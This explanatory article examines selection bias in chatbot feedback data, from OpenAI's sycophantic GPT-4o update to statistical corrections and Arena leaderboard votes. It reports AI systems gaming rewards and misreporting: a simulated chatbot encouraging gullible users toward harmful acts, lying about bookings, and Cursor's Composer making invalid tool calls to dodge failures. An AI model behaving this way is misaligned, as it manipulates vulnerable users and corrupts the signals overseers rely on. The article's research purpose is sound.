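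The model had done well in OpenAI's offline tests and in the A/B test. Some expert testers worried more about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch the model because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's system prompt the day before it began withdrawing the update, to limit the damage. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

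Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the one they released had stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. After the failure, staff concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The version they restored was also sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged at the time.

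Good A/B results can mislead because random assignment doesn't control which users give feedback. Suppose each model is tested on 100,000 users. As with the chatbot in the earlier examples, 80% of the old model's users are satisfied, and feedback comes from 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied ones. The old model therefore gets 800 thumbs-up and 600 thumbs-down, or 57% approval.

The new model flatters people. The flattery thrills 10,000 users who would have been content with the old model, and 5% of them press thumbs-up. Another 10,000 who would have been content find it cloying, but only 1% of them press thumbs-down. Everyone else behaves as before. The developer now gets 1,100 thumbs-up and 700 thumbs-down, so approval has risen to 61% even though true satisfaction has fallen from 80% to 70%. The groups were identical at the start, but the new model drew ratings from 500 of the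 easily thrilled users, while the old one drew ratings from only 100.

Meta avoided part of this problem by dividing hearts by all prompts, so its experiment gives a fair estimate of how much each version changed the number of hearts people left. The share of thumbs-up among ratings can be biased because the model also changes who leaves a rating. OpenAI did not publish how it calculated its A/B measures for this update.

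OpenAI did not isolate self-selection as the cause of the failure. That would have required training one model on volunteered ratings and another on ratings from a random sample of users who all answered, with everything else the same. The second model might well have turned out sycophantic too. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, every participant gave a rating, and the flattering chatbot still got higher ratings. The return figures that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report also suggest this, since they count users who come back the next day whether or not they rate answers.

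Sycophancy also seems to have other sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) covers 13 checkpoints from five lines of open models, including base models that have learned only to predict text. Every base model already tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every checkpoint with further training. The later stages therefore seem to add to sycophancy, but user reactions can't be its only cause.

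Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025, was more sycophantic than its predecessor, but users preferred it. xAI describes a reward that differs from training on user reactions, in which AI models judged style and personality. In blind comparisons on live traffic, users chose the new model over its predecessor 64.78% of the time, The Decoder reported. Those comparisons alone would not have revealed the increase in sycophancy. On xAI's own sycophancy measure, where lower is better, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 in one mode and 0.23 in the other, according to Gizmodo.

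### Learning whom to flatter

Before Meta and OpenAI published these accounts, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a more troubling possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for its time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to do it.

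Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else proper advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The chatbot also targeted these users when the researchers did not tell it they were gullible, which means it could pick up on other cues.

The simulation did not include users who don't leave ratings, but self-selection could make the problem worse in a real product. If the susceptible 2% were ten times as likely to rate as other users, they would supply 17% of the ratings. Weighting their ratings back down to 2% wouldn't remove the incentive to win their approval, because a model that can tell users apart can earn the best ratings from each group without losing approval from the other.

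The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it raised the model's benchmark scores, making the model look safer than it was. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In a booking task where the software always failed, the chatbot stopped lying about having made the booking but learned to talk users out of the trip.

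No real people took part, and the researchers accept that the simulated feedback isn't typical of users in general. Their argument depends only on a small minority rewarding harmful answers. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. Those shares are far below 2%, though Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as the minority got smaller. The figures make a vulnerable minority plausible, but they don't show that any deployed model learned to target it from thumbs data.

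### What developers have disclosed since

In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness, but it did not explain how. Long-term measures could catch advice that people later regret, but a follow-up question reaches only people who still use the product. OpenAI had also proposed an opt-in test phase before some releases, but those testers would also be volunteers.

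OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy on conversations representative of its traffic and used the scores as a reward in training. It then checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o for free users of GPT-5's standard model, and 75% less common for paying users. The sample included answers that nobody had rated, so the figures don't depend on which users chose to give feedback. Their accuracy still depends on how well OpenAI's scoring recognises sycophancy, and OpenAI gave only the relative change.

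OpenAI continued to use user reactions in ChatGPT. GPT-5 launched with a router that chooses which model answers each question, and OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. OpenAI also trains on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, so people who value their privacy more may be missing from that data.

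OpenAI also pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to make the model less sycophantic, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too. Contractors rate the conversations they are assigned, so an answer can be rated even if the user gave no feedback. But they still have to guess what the user needed, and their ratings would represent ChatGPT's traffic only if OpenAI chose the conversations at random.

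### Failures that vanished from the data

The clearest field example of missing cases causing training to go wrong comes from Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on live users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. At first the team discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never counted against it.

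Suppose a model succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks and makes a broken call on 20 of the 30 it fails. If examples with broken calls are discarded, 80 remain, and the model's success rate appears to be 87.5%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which it could do because it had a record of every broken call and knew how to label it. A chatbot developer has a record of every message that users didn't react to, but doesn't know which ones disappointed them.

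Composer later learned a subtler way to avoid bad scores. Because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, it asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely to be caught with real users, who are trying to get something done, than in a simulation. They also report that in an A/B test, the trained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

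A model can also raise its approval rate by giving people fewer things to judge. Cursor trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work, but had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

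## Simulated tests of statistical corrections

Nobody knows how many of a live chatbot's unrated answers were good, so a company that corrects its ratings for self-selection usually can't check the result. Researchers can test a correction in a simulation. They take a dataset in which every answer has a rating, hide most of the ratings by a rule they wrote, apply the correction to the rest, and compare the result with the full data.

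Simulated tests are good at exposing corrections that fail, but they are weaker evidence that a correction works, because a method will look good if it happens to assume the same rule the researchers used to hide the ratings.

### Weighting by known traits

Post-stratification, the reweighting described earlier, weights each topic or other group by its true share of the conversations. Suppose half of the million monthly conversations from the earlier example are about programming and half about recipes, and that 70% of the programmers and 90% of the cooks are satisfied. If 3% of programmers and 1% of cooks leave a rating, whatever they thought of the answer, the developer gets 15,000 ratings from programmers and 5,000 from cooks. The raw thumbs-up share is 75%. Weighting the two topics equally gives the correct figure of 80%.

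Inverse-probability weighting gives each observation a weight of one over its chance of being observed. Here each programmer's rating stands for about 33 conversations and each cook's for 100, and the answer is again 80%. This method is more flexible because a developer can estimate the chance of a rating from many traits at once, such as language, conversation length and whether the user pays. But every kind of conversation must have some chance of getting a rating, so the method cannot account for people whose version of the app has no rating button.

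When developers estimate those chances from known traits, both methods assume that satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same traits are equally likely to rate. Suppose instead that 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users rate, in both topics:

| | Programming | Recipes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True satisfaction | 70% | 90% | 80% |
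| Thumbs-up | 3,500 | 4,500 | 8,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 4,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs-up share | 43.8% | 75% | 57.1% |

Weighting the topics equally now gives 59.4%. Inverse-probability weighting by topic gives the same figure, because the developer sees only that 1.6% of programmers and 1.2% of cooks left a rating. Both corrections remove only 2.2 points of a 22.9-point error. Weighting by the real chances of leaving a rating, 1% for satisfied users and 3% for dissatisfied ones, would give exactly 80%, but the developer can't learn those chances without knowing which of the users who left no rating were satisfied.

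Dividing questions into finer topics helps only to the extent that it separates satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. If the chatbot fails every question about one obscure software library, the ratings on that topic are all thumbs-down, and they are accurate no matter how few users leave one. But most topics contain both good and bad answers, so self-selection can still skew their ratings.

### Modelling the decision to rate

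Selection models are meant to handle this harder case by describing both the quality of the answer and the decision to rate it. The best-known one, published by the economist James Heckman in 1979, has one equation for the value of interest and another for each person's inclination to report it. The unmeasured influences on the two can be correlated, and the model estimates that correlation and uses it to adjust the average.

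The correction assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve. It is much more reliable when something changes how likely people are to report without changing the value being measured. A chatbot developer could create such a change by showing a larger feedback button to a random half of users.

A simplified version for thumbs data shows how much the correction depends on the bell curve. Each user has an inclination to rate, and these inclinations follow the curve. Dissatisfaction raises a user's inclination by a fixed amount, the larger button raises it by another, and the user rates if the total passes a threshold. The developer can solve for the four unknowns (the share of satisfied users, the threshold and the two increases) because the experiment yields four counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down for each button.

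Suppose each button appears in 500,000 conversations. The ordinary one draws 4,000 thumbs-up and 3,000 thumbs-down, and the larger one draws 8,000 thumbs-up. If the larger button also draws about 5,390 thumbs-down, the model estimates a satisfaction rate of 80%. If it draws 6,000, the model estimates 57.1%, with no self-selection. On a bell curve, a fixed boost raises a low response rate by a larger proportion than a higher one, so a doubling of both thumbs-up and thumbs-down fits the model only if the two groups had the same response rate to begin with.

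True satisfaction could be 80% in both cases, and both solutions fit the counts perfectly. The estimate changes by 23 percentage points depending on whether the larger button raises dissatisfied users' response rate from 3% to 5.4% or to 6%, and no theory of button-pressing is precise enough to distinguish between those increases.

A better fit to the data wouldn't show whether values are missing at random. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites a 2008 proof by Molenberghs and colleagues that every model in which values are missing not at random has a counterpart that assumes they are missing at random and fits the observed data equally well.

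### What a mild bias does to PRISM ratings

Kawano and colleagues also simulated what happens when an analyst ignores selection altogether. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated every response from 1 to 100. Participants saw several responses at a time and chose the one they liked best, rating the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the rejected ones 54.1.

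Kawano and colleagues then hid most of the ratings at random, except that they kept ratings of chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate for rejected ones. They analysed the remaining ratings as if they were a random sample, and repeated the exercise 100 times. They set the bias to match that of a typical opt-in online survey panel.

With 5% of the ratings kept (about 3,400), the selection correlation had an absolute value of 0.029. By the formula for effective sample size, the pooled sample is then about as accurate as 63 random ratings. The averages for chosen and rejected responses imply that the pooled sample would understate satisfaction by three to four points out of 100.

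Keeping more ratings didn't reduce the bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. The researchers looked separately at 63 combinations of model and conversation type, with an average of about 1,085 responses each. A rough calculation shows why larger samples make the intervals worse. If the correlation within a combination of average size were also 0.029, the error would be about one standard error when 5% of ratings remain, and about 84% of the intervals would contain the true value. With 20% remaining, the same sampling rule would raise the correlation to about 0.063 and the error to about two standard errors, so only about 45% of the intervals would contain the true value.

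An AI judge didn't solve the problem. Kawano and colleagues had a small model, GPT-5 nano, predict every participant's rating, and then corrected its predictions using the ratings they had kept. But the judge's scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by only about 5 points, compared with about 28 for the participants' own ratings. Based on those figures, the judge would remove only about a fifth of the bias, and the correction would reintroduce the rest because the kept ratings overrepresent rejected responses.

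Post-stratification would have removed the bias here by weighting chosen and rejected responses by their true shares. The chance of keeping a rating depended only on whether the participant chose the response, and PRISM records that choice even for responses whose ratings the researchers hid. A developer who shows users two answers side by side has a similar record, but only for users who pick one, and whether real users rate an answer is unlikely to depend only on one recorded choice.

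### Cisco's test of prior knowledge

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco tested whether rough knowledge of how users behave can make up for missing ratings. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. They counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which put true satisfaction at 62.5%.

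Software then sorted the prompts into 18 topics. Each topic got its own response rate for satisfied users, between 2% and 12%, and its own multiplier for dissatisfied users, between 1 and a maximum that the researchers varied. These rates and multipliers determined which answers received feedback. With a maximum of 10, users rated 16.7% of answers, far more than in most real products.

The most successful method was Bayesian, which means that it combined the data with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. The prior held that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time, and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. It allowed a fair amount of uncertainty around both figures and left satisfaction itself open. The table gives each method's error in percentage points:

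| Largest multiplier for dissatisfied users | No correction | Weighting by topic | Prior on response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting by topic was almost perfect when response rates differed only between topics, but poor once dissatisfied users responded more than satisfied users on the same topic, as the programming and recipe example suggests. Four Bayesian models without the informative prior also did badly, missing by 22 to 33 percentage points when the maximum multiplier was 10. One of them overestimated satisfaction, putting it at 85%.

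According to the paper's summary, the informed method is off by 4 to 13 points and uncorrected feedback by 25 to 43. The 25 appears to be a misprint for 2.5, the uncorrected error when satisfied and dissatisfied users responded at equal rates. In that case the informed method was off by 12.5 points, five times as much, because it corrected for a bias that didn't exist.

The prior was also well matched to the simulation. Response rates were spread evenly between 2% and 12%, so they averaged 7%, the centre of the prior. Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated this figure for their simulator. With a maximum multiplier of 10, the typical multiplier was about 3.2, not far from the assumed 2.5. In all 50 repetitions at that setting, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value, but they were typically 40 points wide, so they would be little help in choosing between two versions of a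 chatbot.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the assumed multiplier rather than from the rest of the model. With a maximum of 10, one of the models without the informative prior, which in effect only weighted by topic, estimated satisfaction at 36.4%. Simply multiplying those odds by 2.5 gives 58.8%, which is closer to the truth than the full model's 54.8%, at least in this one simulation.

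The method would also be difficult to use on live traffic. The software couldn't assign 49% of the answers to a topic, so the researchers dropped them. A company that did the same would be estimating satisfaction for only about half of its conversations, and it might leave out unusual requests, which may well be the ones a chatbot handles worst.

#### Reading the prior off a dashboard

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a company can set the prior from its own dashboard without labels, but this requires a guess at the satisfaction rate, for which they propose 50%.

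That guess largely determines the answer. Suppose the dashboard has 8,000 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down. If half of users are satisfied, dissatisfied users must be 0.75 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. Multiplying the observed odds of 4 to 3 by 0.75 gives even odds, or 50% satisfaction. Under the same assumption, any other pair of counts would also give 50%. In the paper's worked example, 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. The recipe then gives response rates of 10% for satisfied users and 20% for dissatisfied users, which again fit the observed feedback only if half of users are satisfied.

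The researchers deny that this is circular. They say the prior is wide enough to absorb a wrong guess, and that a company can set it once and keep it across model versions as long as the feedback buttons don't change. The full model wouldn't return exactly 50%, because it allows for uncertainty in the guess. But the prior would still pull the estimate towards the guess. The resulting error was small for UltraFeedback because its true rate, 62.5%, was close to 50%, but it could be large for a product that satisfied 90% of its users.

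So the knowledge can't come from the channel alone. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest one good additional source, a small set of conversations whose quality people have judged.

In the main simulation, the informed model and the topic-weighting model scored almost equally on a standard test of predictive accuracy, although one missed the true satisfaction rate by 8 points and the other by 26. Such tests are therefore a poor basis for choosing between models. They measure how well a model predicts the feedback that arrives, and both models predicted it well.

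The paper reports a real deployment in which user feedback suggested that 34% of answers were good, while the "recovered" true figure was 83%. These figures come from an earlier filing by the company, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025). The filing describes the correction system, so the 83% may be that system's output rather than an independent check. If the whole gap arose within topics, dissatisfied users would have been about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, well above the 1.5 to 6 times that the Cisco researchers consider typical. Differences between topics could explain some of the gap, since response rates reportedly varied by a factor of 28 across topics.

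### Correcting the reward model

A developer who trains on reactions needs a corrected score for each answer rather than one corrected average. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes a method called ImplicitRM for signals such as copying, where users can show that they liked an answer but have no way to show that they didn't. It sorts answers into four groups:

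| | User inclined to act | User not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| User liked the answer | Copied | Not copied |
| User disliked the answer | Not copied | Not copied |

Only one group leaves a trace, so ImplicitRM estimates probabilities for the others. One model estimates how likely the user was to be pleased, and a second, the propensity model, estimates how likely the user was to act. If the estimates are 80% and 10% for an answer that the user didn't copy, the chance of no copy is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1, or 92%, and the chance that the user was pleased but didn't act is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The answer therefore has a 72/92, or 78%, chance of having pleased the user, and training counts it as 78% of a success. A developer who treated silence as dislike would have counted it as a failure. Training then updates both models, recalculates the probabilities and repeats.

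The method relies on the strong assumptions that a copy always means approval and that, among users who get the same answer to the same prompt, those who liked it are no more likely to act than those who didn't. The researchers' proof that their training objective is unbiased also assumes that the estimated group probabilities are the true ones.

The difficulty is estimating those two probabilities, because only their product can be estimated from the data for any kind of answer. A copy rate of 8% could come from probabilities of 80% and 10%, or of 16% and 50%. The two models also play interchangeable roles in the training formulas, so swapping them would explain the copies equally well. Any separation of taste from habit must therefore come from the models' design and starting point.

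ImplicitRM nevertheless did well in simulations. The researchers took three datasets with complete ratings, turned some of the positive ratings into simulated copies and hid the rest. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average:

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best of 14 other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
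| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The gain over the best rival was modest. The gain over treating silence as dislike was large, but the simulation seems to have left out the problem that matters most for training. As the paper describes it, pleased users' reactions were recorded at random, so a pleased user was equally likely to react to any answer. In the earlier example of a plain and an effusive answer, training went wrong because people who liked the effusive answer were twice as likely to leave a heart as people who liked the plain one. If all pleased users react at the same rate, treating silence as dislike shrinks every score by the same factor and, given enough data, leaves the ranking intact. The shrinkage lowers R², even though a chatbot trained on the scores would learn much the same thing.

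The researchers also trained chatbots with the different reward models. An AI judge rated 92.6% of one chatbot's responses to a set of harmful requests as safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% after training that treated silence as dislike. Shrinkage alone wouldn't explain that difference, so ImplicitRM probably ranked answers better too. However, the simulated users in this test always approved of the safer answers. Real people who ask for something harmful may well copy the answer that provides it, just as users in public chat logs often praised models for complying with inappropriate requests. If so, a perfect correction for who reacts would teach the chatbot more accurately that those users wanted harmful answers.

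### Inferring who pays attention

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) tries to correct for a different weakness in user feedback, which is that some people click at random when a chatbot asks which of two answers is better. It proposes taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other, and tracking how often each user picks the stronger model's answer.

Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins among careful people, and let $\eta$ be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. The user then picks the stronger model with probability

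$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

If careful people prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, a user who picks it 74% of the time has an attentiveness of 1, and one who picks it 62% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5. The developer can then discard the least attentive users' votes before training.

Here too, the formula needs a quantity that can't be estimated from the votes alone. If users pick the stronger model 60% of the time, they may all be paying full attention to a model that deserves to win 60% of comparisons, or they may be mostly clicking at random while it deserves to win all of them. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few tens of comparisons to estimate $\mu$, the share that the stronger model deserves to win. This is reasonable, but fifty judgments would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. With $\mu$ anywhere between 62%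 and 86%, the attentiveness of someone who picks the stronger model 62% of the time could be anything from 0.33 to 1.

The test used 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and a reward model stood in for careful judgment. Removing the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting point by 1 to 6 points in all four main experiments. When both answers came from the same model, removing them had no effect, because careful and careless users then pick each side equally often.

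Cai and Li's method addresses careless answers and provides no information about people who skip the comparison. It could also make the sample less representative. Someone who sincerely prefers short answers may often pick the weaker model because it writes less. The formula would class that person as inattentive, and the filter would remove a minority preference from the training data. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or topics when the models' relative strengths vary, which might help if the developer can identify the right groups.

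### Sensitivity analysis

Some of these corrections use traits that the developer has recorded for both rated and unrated conversations, such as language, topic and subscription status. Weighting can make the rated conversations match overall traffic on those traits. This is worth doing, and it requires no assumption about how satisfied the users who didn't leave ratings were, unless the developer treats the result as the true satisfaction rate.

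The other corrections rely on assumptions for part of the answer. A selection model relies on the shape of a curve, Cisco's method on a prior on response rates, and ImplicitRM on the way its two models divide up the copy rate. Such assumptions can be reasonable, and an analyst who knows something about users should use them. But a single corrected figure doesn't show how much of the result came from the data.

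Sensitivity analysis means repeating the estimate under a range of assumptions and reporting how the conclusion changes. For the developer with 8,000 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down, the assumption is how much likelier dissatisfied users are to rate than satisfied ones:

| Dissatisfied users' rate, relative to satisfied users' | Corrected satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 0.67 times | 47.1% |
| 1 time | 57.1% |
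| 1.5 times | 66.7% |
| 2.25 times | 75.0% |
| 3 times | 80.0% |
| 6 times | 88.9% |

Suppose the company will release the model only if at least 75% of users are satisfied. The ratings support a release only if dissatisfied users are at least 2.25 times as likely to rate as satisfied users. People who disagree about the release can then debate this ratio and look for evidence on it. If the report gave only a corrected satisfaction rate of 80%, they could not tell that the decision depended on the ratio.

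Morandi and Viswanathan recommend the same kind of check for their own method, with companies varying the prior within plausible limits. If the answer changes dramatically, they say, the data don't contain enough information, whichever correction the company uses. Their experiments varied the bias in the simulation and kept the prior fixed. The calculator version of their method gives an idea of what the check would find. Multipliers from about 1.4 to 4.6 are quite ordinary under their prior, and applying that range to the topic-weighted estimate of 36.4% gives a satisfaction rate anywhere from 44% to 72%.

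The analyst still has to choose the range, and someone who wants a particular result can choose a narrow one. Setting the range before looking at the ratings makes that harder. Publishing the tipping point, such as the 2.25 above, helps more, because readers can then judge whether the true value is likely to be above or below it.

Developers can apply the same reasoning to training. In the earlier example, 0.09% of readers left a heart on the plain answer and 0.14% on the effusive one. The effusive answer pleased more people only if the readers it pleased were less than 1.56 times as likely to leave a heart as those pleased by the plain answer. If a developer can't rule out a higher ratio, the hearts don't show which answer people prefer, and a reward model shouldn't learn a preference from them.

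## Votes on public model leaderboards

A vote between two answers to the same question avoids one weakness of hearts and thumbs, because even a very strict voter applies the same standard to both answers. The best-known public ranking built on such votes is Arena, which was called LMArena for a time.

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, calling a tie or marking both as bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also compare models they pick by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes don't count towards the ranking.

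Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the usual reward model also uses. Each chatbot gets one score, and a chatbot that leads another by $d$ points should win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the votes between them. A 70-point lead gives 60%. If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, A should beat C 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. A tie counts as half a win for each chatbot.

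Arena's scores show only how models compare with one another. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that in 2025 Arena fixed one older model at 1,114 points and scored the others relative to it. If every chatbot became much more helpful but the gaps between them stayed the same, the scores would not change.

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its text chat ranking, based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the second-place model. A 7-point lead means winning about 51% of the votes between the two models.

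Arena as a whole, which also covers images, video and coding, is much larger. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, says in *$100M in eight months* that by mid-2026 it had more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. The ratio of votes to conversations doesn't show what share of people vote when asked, because Arena also has a mode with no voting.

### What Arena randomises

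Arena chooses which two models appear in each comparison. Publicly available models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading models can appear more often, according to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026. Arena weights the votes to cancel these differences and says this keeps its scores unbiased however it sets the chances. This method is inverse-probability weighting, and the conditions for it are favourable because Arena sets the probabilities itself and doesn't have to estimate them.

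Visitors choose whether to come, what to ask, whether to vote and how many times. Arena doesn't know the probability of any of those choices, so it can't reweight the votes to correct for them.

Little is known about who the voters are. Arena mentions AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but does not give each group's share. More is known about their prompts. In data LMArena collected in mid-2025, slightly more than half were in English and 26% involved coding. In November 2026, a separate ranking from Arena (2026) for software and IT services contained 3,086,586 votes, about a third of the total for text chat. Claude Opus 4.7, on its high setting, ranked fifth there and tenth overall, so a change in the share of programmers could change its overall position.

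Voters' preferences also vary with the language they write in. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split public Arena votes by the language of the prompt, the only information about the voter in the data. It calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would favour different models in a pair. For the five pairs with the most disagreement, this happened 42% to 47% of the time. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against a version of Claude Opus 4 when people wrote in languages other than English, although Opus was stronger overall.

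Voters who stay longer also have more influence. Arena draws new models after each vote and lets the conversation continue. In the 2025 data, about 30% of votes came after the first one in a session, and one session contained 118 votes. When LMArena counted every vote instead of only the first, the scores of all the Gemini models fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose. This may be partly because both new models receive the previous winner's answer as context, and Gemini models did better when that answer came from another Gemini model.

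Arena tells visitors, "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." More votes reduce random error, but they make the ranking more representative only if they come from underrepresented people or cover underrepresented questions. Another hundred votes from a programmer who already votes every day would make it less representative.

### Small gaps at the top

Visitors decide whether to vote after reading both answers, so their opinion of the answers can affect whether they vote. Suppose that of 1,000 visitors, 600 mildly prefer a careful model and 400 strongly prefer an entertaining one. If 20% of the first group and 40% of the second vote, the careful model gets 120 votes and the entertaining one gets 160. On the Elo scale, the careful model would lead by about 70 points if everyone voted, but it trails by about 50.

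As with thumbs data, the comparison is valid only if people who prefer one model are about as likely to respond as people who prefer the other. Near the top of the ranking, even a small difference in turnout can change the order. If two models were equally popular, but 20.8% of the people who preferred the first voted and only 20% of those who preferred the second did, the first would lead by 7 points. The current lead is that size, and no one could tell from nine million votes whether such a difference in turnout had produced it.

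Close scores also make the ranking sensitive to individual votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched an older public set of 57,477 Arena votes for the smallest number whose removal would change the winner. Removing two votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

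In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview unexpectedly lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Bradley–Terry weights such upsets heavily because each vote pulls on a score in proportion to how unexpected the result is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one upset cancels 19 expected wins.

Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes to remove, whereas losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Their dataset was also far smaller than today's. Basketball rankings were similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team. MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was more robust. Changing its winner required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments, although it covered only six models.

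More votes do help with this kind of fragility, though not with differences in turnout.

### Stricter voters and a steady ranking

Voters' standards can change even when the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They included only battles between two unchanged models, such as dated versions that developers promised not to change and models with published weights, and tracked the votes on each pair over time.

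The share of votes marking both answers as bad averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

One possible explanation is that harsher people joined the site. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing voters with themselves:

| Votes compared, always on the same pairs of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
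|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 points |
| Votes from 2024 only | 1.91 points |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| The same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 points |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

If only the mix of voters had changed, the third and fourth rows would be close to zero, so that change can't be the whole cause. The evidence is imperfect because Arena identifies voters by network address, which several people in an office or household may share. The third row also covers only the 6% of voters who came back over at least a month, and the fourth covers far fewer.

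The last row is harder to interpret. People who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. They may have already used better chatbots elsewhere, or they may have been a different kind of person. Chen and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations.

Harder questions could also produce harsher verdicts. The vote records contain no prompts, but they include labels for language, difficulty and other features. Accounting for these reduced the monthly rise only slightly, to 1.57 points, and the rise was still 1.30 points for easy English prompts. The questions may have become harder in ways the labels did not capture, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the change. It is less clear whether voters expected more or became better at spotting mistakes.

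#### What happened to the ranking

In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The estimated change was 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the total change over the 7.4 months. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. A voter who becomes stricter may reject two answers they would once have accepted, but can still tell which is better.

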